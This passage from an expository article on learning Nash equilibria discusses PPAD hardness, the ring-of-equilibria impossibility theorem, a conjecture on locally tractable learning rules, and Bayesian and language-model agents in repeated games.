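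With two players, communication is much less of an obstacle, because they could describe their whole payoff tables to each other in a number of rounds roughly proportional to the size of the tables. The difficulty is then computing an equilibrium, which is among the hardest problems in a class called PPAD. Every problem in PPAD amounts to following a path through an exponentially large network from one known end to another end, which must exist. Most computer scientists doubt that P = PPAD, which is the claim that a computer could solve all these problems in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size).

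Independent learners face the same difficulty. Suppose a deterministic rule took polynomial time to compute in each round and brought the players close to equilibrium within a polynomial number of rounds in every two-player game. A computer could then find an approximate equilibrium in polynomial time by simulating both players. P would therefore equal PPAD, because even finding a sufficiently accurate approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete. This argument does not exclude rules that are quick to compute in each round but converge slowly.

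### A game with a ring of equilibria

Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, found an obstacle that has nothing to do with time or information. It arises in this game, which Kohlberg and Mertens introduced in 1986:

| | Column: first | Column: second | Column: third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row: first | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Row: second | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
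| Row: third | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

Six of the nine cells are equilibria. In each, both players have another action that gives them the same payoff as their current one. From (first, first), for example, the column player can shift gradually to its third action without lowering its payoff, and every mixture on the way is also an equilibrium. The row player can then shift from its first action to its second in the same way, and so on through all six cells. The equilibria form a closed ring of six straight segments. The exact payoff ties make this game degenerate, but almost all games are nondegenerate.

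The theorem covers any continuous, deterministic rule that moves players according to their current strategies alone. The rule may use every player's payoffs, so it need not be uncoupled. In this game, no such rule can have the ring of equilibria as its only long-run behaviour. The set of all strategy profiles has no holes, so a rule that drew all players onto the ring in a stable way would continuously shrink a solid set onto a ring. This is impossible for the same reason that a disc cannot be shrunk onto its rim without tearing.

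The result depends on a strict definition of convergence, which counts a path as a cycle if arbitrarily small errors could return it to its start. Suppose players follow a rule that takes them straight towards one chosen equilibrium on the ring but slows them to a stop at any equilibrium. The rule converges in the ordinary sense, because players reach an equilibrium from every start. But small errors could push them off the ring at some other point. They would then cross to the chosen equilibrium, and further small errors could carry them back along the ring. This loop counts as a cycle, so the rule does not converge under the strict definition.

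Milionis and colleagues extended the theorem to approximate equilibria. If payoffs are between 0 and 1 and $\varepsilon$ is at most about 0.09, no rule has exactly the $\varepsilon$-equilibria of this game as its long-run behaviour. For smaller $\varepsilon$, the same holds for all games with sufficiently similar payoffs, most of which are non-degenerate.

Non-degenerate games, however, pose no such obstacle for exact equilibria. Milionis and colleagues proved that players in any such game converge, even in the strict sense, if they move straight towards one fixed equilibrium at a speed proportional to how much they could gain by deviating. But this method requires finding that equilibrium first, and they conjectured that this kind of difficulty is unavoidable.

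### The conjecture about cheap steps

Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) made this suspicion precise in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*. They call a rule *locally tractable* if players can compute its next step from any profile in polynomial time, with no limit on the number of steps. They conjecture that if some locally tractable rule converges to a Nash equilibrium from every starting point in every game, then P = PPAD.

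Gradient ascent and the replicator dynamics are locally tractable, and both fail to reach a Nash equilibrium in some games. If the conjecture is true and P differs from PPAD, every other continuous, deterministic, locally tractable rule must also fail in some game, even if its players know everyone's payoffs and have unlimited time.

The conjecture itself is open, but Biggar and colleagues proved three special cases:

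- If the rule that moves players straight towards an equilibrium is locally tractable in all games, then P = PPAD.
- They constructed a second convergent rule, which divides the strategy space into slices and steers players towards a different equilibrium in each. If this rule is locally tractable in all non-degenerate games, then NP = RP. Every problem whose solutions are easy to check would then have an efficient randomised algorithm.
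- Suppose that any locally tractable convergent rule comes with an efficiently computable measure of progress, a number that improves at every step until the players reach equilibrium. Then PPAD equals CLS, a class that most researchers believe to be smaller.

The tram game illustrates the proof of the first result. From the profile $(0.5, 0.5)$, the straight-line rule moves the players in the direction $(-0.25, -0.3)$, so after a distance $\lambda$ they are at $(0.5 - 0.25\lambda,\; 0.5 - 0.3\lambda)$. The inspector is indifferent when the first number is 1/4, and the passenger is indifferent when the second is 1/5. Both happen at $\lambda = 1$, so the line given by a single step contains the equilibrium. Biggar and colleagues show that a computer can find any equilibrium on a given line in polynomial time, so computing one step of this rule is as hard as computing the equilibrium.

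A general proof would have to cover rules whose steps reveal much less. Biggar and colleagues describe a contest in which a prover asks for an unknown convergent rule's steps at polynomially many profiles and then tries to name an approximate equilibrium. If P differs from PPAD, an adversary can always win by giving answers that fit some convergent rule but that the prover could have computed unaided. A proof of the conjecture will therefore probably have to rely on how a rule works as well as on the steps it produces.

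Neither the 2022 theorem nor the conjecture covers random search. In two-player games, the theorem for regret testing holds even when the game is degenerate. A regret tester's daily calculation is trivial, but its search is long because equilibria are hard to find.

### Inferring the opponent's strategy

Players can also infer the opponent's strategy from past play. In a method from 2003, which Foster and Young summarise in their paper on regret testing, each player holds a hypothesis about the opponent's action frequencies and plays a smoothed best reply to it. The player occasionally tests this hypothesis against recent play and draws a new one at random if the data make it too improbable. With suitably tightened settings, behaviour converges in probability to the set of Nash equilibria in every finite game.

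Bayesian players assign initial probabilities to all the strategies they think their opponents might use, update them after every round and best-reply to the resulting forecast. Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 that such players eventually play almost as in a Nash equilibrium of the *repeated* game if their initial beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that these beliefs never give probability zero to something that can actually happen. Foster and Young point out that this condition is difficult to satisfy when players don't know their opponents' payoffs. Each player's initial beliefs must allow for the opponent's actual behaviour, which depends on the opponent's own beliefs and payoffs.

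In March 2026, Kang's *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* adapted this approach to language-model agents. These agents do not reliably maximise expected payoffs, so Kang assumes that an agent samples one hypothesis about its opponent from its current beliefs and plays a best reply to it. If the beliefs eventually settle on hypotheses that call for the same reply as the opponent's actual strategy, the agent ends up playing that reply despite the sampling.

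Kang's main theorem is that the agents' future play eventually comes close to what an approximate Nash equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game would produce. In that game, agents care about future payoffs and can respond to past actions, so their play can be very different from an equilibrium of the matrix game. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, both agents may stay silent in every round because each expects the other to retaliate against a betrayal, although mutual betrayal is the only equilibrium of a single round.

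The theorem also excludes matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors by assumption. Kang describes the excluded games as those without a pure equilibrium, but the formal condition excludes fewer games. The tram game satisfies the condition because a passenger who always pays gets −2, the most he can guarantee himself with any strategy.

Two further theorems do concern the matrix game. In the first, each agent predicts a single next action for its opponents and plays a pure best reply. Play eventually reaches an equilibrium if the agents learn to predict correctly. Since these agents never randomise, that equilibrium must be pure, so in a game with only mixed equilibria at least one agent will not learn to predict correctly. The second theorem allows mixed strategies, but it assumes that each agent has a finite list of hypotheses that includes the opponent's true strategy, and that the agent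 eventually identifies that strategy or one that leads to the same payoffs.
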